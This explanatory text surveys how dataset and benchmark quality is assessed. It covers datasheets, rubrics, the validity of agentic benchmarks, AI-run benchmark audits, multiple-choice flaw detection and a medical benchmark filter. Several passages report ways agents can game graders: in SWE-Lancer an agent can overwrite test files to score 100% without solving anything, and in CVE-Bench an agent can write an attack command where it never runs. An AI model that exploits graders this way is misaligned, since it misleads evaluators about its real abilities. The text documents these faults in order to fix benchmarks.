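Many conferences encourage the makers of a dataset to fill in a datasheet, a form with open questions about how they collected and processed the data. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, argue that such forms make a dataset more transparent but don't measure its quality. If a maker answers that "trained annotators labelled the data", a reviewer has no standard for deciding whether that is good enough. Conference checklists with yes-or-no answers can't easily record that people labelled some of the data and a language model labelled the rest.

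Winata and colleagues propose DataRubrics, which has ten dimensions, including the source of the data, the annotators, the guidelines they followed and the quality checks. For each dimension, a rater chooses from defined labels, gives a reason and cites the supporting passage. A dataset can have several labels in one dimension. The format is strict enough for a language model to fill in, and the team used GPT-4.1 mini to rate papers from eight conferences. BetterBench also has a rubric, but people have to apply it by hand. Winata and colleagues also object that it treats a paper at a major conference as better than one at a workshop, because the venue is weak evidence of the data's quality.

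People make many mistakes when they apply a rubric. In one study, experts labelled 100 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and a second expert reviewed each set of labels. When the team rechecked 100 of the labels with the help of GPT-4.1 mini's output, 26% were still wrong, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Even the lower end of that range is a high error rate for labels that had already been reviewed.

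DataRubrics can make documentation comparable, but it measures only documentation, because raters must rely strictly on what the paper contains. Accepted and rejected NeurIPS papers included annotation guidelines at similar rates. Winata and colleagues take this as a sign that the conference's policy influences even rejected papers. It may also mean that having guidelines is a poor predictor of whether reviewers will consider a dataset good.

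### MMLU on five checklist items

The facts about MMLU from earlier sections show what such items can and can't detect. The first, second and last items below are from BetterBench, the third is from HOW2BENCH, and the fourth is in both.

| Item | MMLU | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the subject took part | Students copied the questions from free websites | Source reliability |
| The paper explains how the tasks represent the ability | Exam questions in 57 subjects stand for what a model learned in pretraining | Relevance |
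| Someone checked the data | Experts later found faults in about 6.5% of questions | Data accuracy |
| The makers state a licence | The MIT licence, applied to other people's questions | Compliance |
| The results include error estimates | With 15,908 questions, the margin at a score of 80% is only about 0.6 points | Scale |

The licence item is the clearest example of a benchmark earning points for a formality. MMLU meets it with a licence that its makers may have had no right to grant. A stricter item would require them to show where each question came from and who owns it.

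The item on checking the data has a similar weakness, because even an honest, detailed account of a careful process does not show that the data are correct. FrontierMath's makers documented their expert reviews well enough to satisfy any such item. They estimated an error rate of about 5% but later found one of 42%.

Documentation makes errors easier to find, as the public pylint test in SWE-bench Verified shows. Published data and code let outsiders check the answers, so a checklist could award points for the result of that check separately from publication. Reuel and colleagues left construct validity out of BetterBench because experts in each field would need to analyze it in depth, and checking the answers properly would often require the same experts.

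### Valid tasks and valid outcomes

Agent benchmarks give a model tools as well as instructions, so they have more parts that can fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible faults into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability under test. A coding task that needs a program missing from the agent's computer fails this criterion. A benchmark has outcome validity if the grader reports success exactly when the agent has completed the task, which isn't the case when a test passes a broken patch.

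The team's best example is τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop by editing a database. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, so the grader checks that the database has not changed. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

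The fault also distorts comparisons between working agents. An agent that completes a tenth of the permitted requests and gives up on everything else would score 44%. Requiring the agent to tell the customer why it refused could prevent this.

Zhu and colleagues classify the do-nothing agent as a failure of task validity in one part of their paper and of outcome validity in another. Both fit, because the agent shows no knowledge of the ticket rules and the grader credits a refusal that never happened. The distinction is more useful as a reminder to check both the task and the grader than as a way to sort faults.

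"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" assessed ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in how they reported their results. The paper also used experiments to measure the effects of the new faults it highlighted, which most users of checklists don't do. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving any tasks. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks were broken because websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which made one agent's score in that part 28 points too low. Documentation written at release could not have revealed the OSWorld fault, so evaluators have to repeat this kind of check.

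The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench during its development. This benchmark tests whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the intruder sends a database a command to pause if a guess about its contents is right, then times the reply. The grader only looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command where it never ran. This fault alone had raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

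### An AI agent that audits 168 benchmarks

Applying a checklist by hand takes experts a long time, so researchers have begun to use AI agents instead. The largest such audit so far, reported in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, May 2026), covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks came from the release reports of five recent models, and the rest from papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. For most of the larger benchmarks, the team audited a sample of 100 to 500 tasks.

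1. An agent downloads the benchmark's data and code and arranges the files for every task in a standard form.
2. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.7, reads each task's instructions, tests and answer key. It looks for faults in the instructions, the computing environment and the grading.
3. It rates each fault by imagining five experienced developers who see only the instructions. A fault is minor if they could work out what the task requires with some effort, and major if they almost certainly could not, or if the tests check something else.
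4. It records the files that support its finding and suggests a repair.

In a typical environment fault, the agent is told to search a project's history with a program that isn't installed. A typical grading fault is a test that rejects a correct answer because it doesn't end with a blank line.

The auditor found major faults in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Mathematics had the lowest rate of major faults, at 13.2%, and safety the highest, at 42.2%. Medicine was close behind at 41.5%, but three of its 17 benchmarks accounted for about half of its flagged tasks. Without them, the medical rate would be below 30%. The auditor flagged 195 of 200 tasks in ClinBench. When nearly every task in a benchmark is flagged, the likely cause is a single shared fault, such as a badly designed grader or a file that the first agent failed to download.

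People then checked 56 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks and judged 73% correct and another 18% partly correct. If 73% of major findings were correct across all the benchmarks and every flagged task had only one, about 19% of all tasks would have a major fault. The true share may be a little higher, because flagged tasks had 1.6 major findings on average and a single correct one means the task is faulty.

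To measure how many faults the auditor missed, which a check of flagged tasks can't reveal, Wang and colleagues used three lists of known faults. One came from the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, who had repaired their benchmark independently. The other two came from the makers of BenchGuard, a similar auditing tool. The auditor, in this case the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6, found 39 of the 57 known faults and partly identified another 8.

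Comparing its results with earlier audits gives a more mixed picture.

| Benchmark | Tasks with major faults, according to the AI auditor | Earlier estimate of faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.2% | At least 16.4% (OpenAI) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 11.6% | About 30% (OpenAI) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.4% | 15.4% (its makers) |

The definitions differ, so the columns would not match exactly even if every auditor were perfect. The auditor flagged the pylint and SymPy tasks that OpenAI had singled out. But it rated only 21 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as having major faults, so at least 61 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty did not receive that rating. OpenAI's engineers could see how models had failed, while this version of the auditor read only the task's files.

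A second version also reads records of agents attempting the tasks. On eight benchmarks, this raised the share of tasks rated as having major faults by an average of 8.5 percentage points, and people judged 23 of a sample of 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified correct. On average, the cheaper first version gave a major rating to only 53% of the major problems that the second version found, although Wang and colleagues present the agreement between the two as support for the cheaper one.

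Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly ten points and changed some rankings. An auditor that sees failed attempts might flag tasks just because they are hard, and removing those would raise scores even if the tasks were sound. Wang and colleagues tested for this and report that failures did not explain the additional findings.

### Flaws in multiple-choice questions

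BenchMarker is a toolkit for auditing multiple-choice tests, with rules borrowed from teachers. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, built it after finding that 23% of 39 multiple-choice datasets reported no quality control. Language models use it to look for three flaws:

- **Contamination.** The toolkit searches the web for the question and its answer.
- **Shortcuts.** Three models see only the options and try to pick the answer. If they succeed, they also guess what the question was. With the options "styrofoam plates", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can", a model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. If it works out that the question is about recycling, BenchMarker doesn't count the success as a shortcut.
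- **Bad writing.** The toolkit applies 19 rules for exam questions, such as having one right answer and avoiding vague terms.

The condition on shortcuts makes a large difference for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Models could answer 83% of its questions from the answer options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts.

The team audited up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. They found 47% of TruthfulQA questions and 45% of MMLU questions online. In seven of the benchmarks, more than 90% of questions appeared to break at least two writing rules, a number of violations that teachers consider unacceptable. Ten models averaged 75% on such questions and 83% on the others. When only the better-written questions were used, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. Random selections of the same size changed the ranking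 less.

These rates depend on how well the models judge the questions. Agreement with human labels, again measured by kappa, was 0.61 for shortcuts, 0.53 for writing and 0.44 for contamination, so many individual judgments must be wrong. Some rules are also questionable for tests of models. "None of the above" as an option may confuse a student, but an evaluator may want to know whether a model can reject every other option.

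BenchMarker is poor at detecting wrong answer keys. MMLU and MMLU-Redux both break 12% of the writing rules on average, even though experts corrected many of MMLU's keys to make MMLU-Redux. A clear question with four plausible options can still have the wrong one marked as correct.

The BenchMarker toolkit can catch repairs that cause new problems. MMLU-Pro added answer options written by language models to make MMLU harder. According to BenchMarker, this raised the share of questions with a correct option marked wrong from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The keyed answer is "zero", but the added option "does not change" means the same thing. Using a model to correct questions can also introduce errors. When GPT-5.2 tried to correct flawed TruthfulQA questions, the share with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the questions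 gained a new error.

### Auditors with the same blind spots

Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as the auditor and took some of the benchmarks from that model's release report. If the auditor and the tested models have the same misconception, the auditor will accept a wrong answer key that matches it and may reject a correct one that doesn't. Using auditors from several companies would help only partly, because their models also make some of the same mistakes.

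A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys. The auditor finds 35 of the wrong keys and misses 15 because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote them. It also flags 13 sound questions that it answers incorrectly, so 73% of its 48 findings are correct, as in the human check. Two models each answer 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly. One is closely related to the auditor and makes all the same mistakes, while the other makes none of them.

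| | Auditor's relative | Equally able rival |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the audit | 87.0% | 85.5% |
| Score after removing the flagged questions | 91.4% | 88.4% |

Both scores move closer to 90%, but the gap between the scores of two equally good models roughly doubles. This is the worst case, since two models rarely make all the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues' checks would not detect the effect, because they didn't compare models related to the auditor with other models.

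The risk is smaller for faults that need no specialist judgement. If the auditor reports a missing program, a person can confirm it in a minute. The risk is greater for a disputed diagnosis or chemical reaction, where the person checking may also tend to believe a fluent explanation. To find the 15 missed keys, somebody would have to read a random sample of the questions that the auditor passed.

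### From 388 medical benchmarks to four

*InclusionMed* (2026), published in November by the InclusionMed Collaboration, describes a filter built from such criteria. The team wanted a small set of benchmarks for comparing medical AI models and collected 388 candidates. It then applied six criteria in turn:

1. **Healthcare relevance.** The tasks address a real need in healthcare.
2. **Trustworthiness.** The answers and the scoring have a sound medical basis. Benchmarks that AI generated entirely fail.
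3. **Availability and permitted use.** Evaluators can obtain the tasks and code, and the licence lets them use these.
4. **Complementary coverage.** The benchmark adds something that the others lack.
5. **Timeliness and data independence.** The answers are up to date, and there are safeguards against contamination.
6. **Discriminative capacity.** Published scores differ enough to separate models.

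A language model gathered the evidence and proposed many of the verdicts, and people reviewed them. Eight benchmarks met all six criteria. Availability was probably one of the harder ones to meet, since only 104 of the 388 candidates came with enough material for someone else to run them directly.

The team then ran the same eight models on each of the eight remaining benchmarks. It dropped a benchmark if the top three models all scored at least 85, or if the standard deviation of the eight scores was 4 points or less. The first rule removed three tests of medical knowledge, and the second removed HealthBench, a set of health conversations. That left four benchmarks, about 1% of the candidates.

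Running the benchmarks removed half of those that had looked good on paper, so the extra work was worthwhile. But the two rules only show whether a benchmark can rank current models. A hospital could still use a saturated test of medical knowledge to confirm that a model knows the basics, if the test's answer key is correct.

The filter also left large gaps. None of the four benchmarks mainly tests how well models help patients and the public. The team added its own private benchmark. Among the tasks in the final set whose country the team could identify, 94% relate to the United States. Choosing benchmarks for complementary coverage can't fill such gaps if no suitable benchmark passes the other criteria.

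None of the six criteria covers benchmark size. One of the four remaining benchmarks has only 22 tasks but accounts for a fifth of the overall score. If each task were marked simply right or wrong, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 points, which alone would add about 4 points of uncertainty to the overall score. Partial credit makes the true margin smaller, but the top three models' overall scores of 49.1, 48.9 and 48.9 are still too close to rank them.
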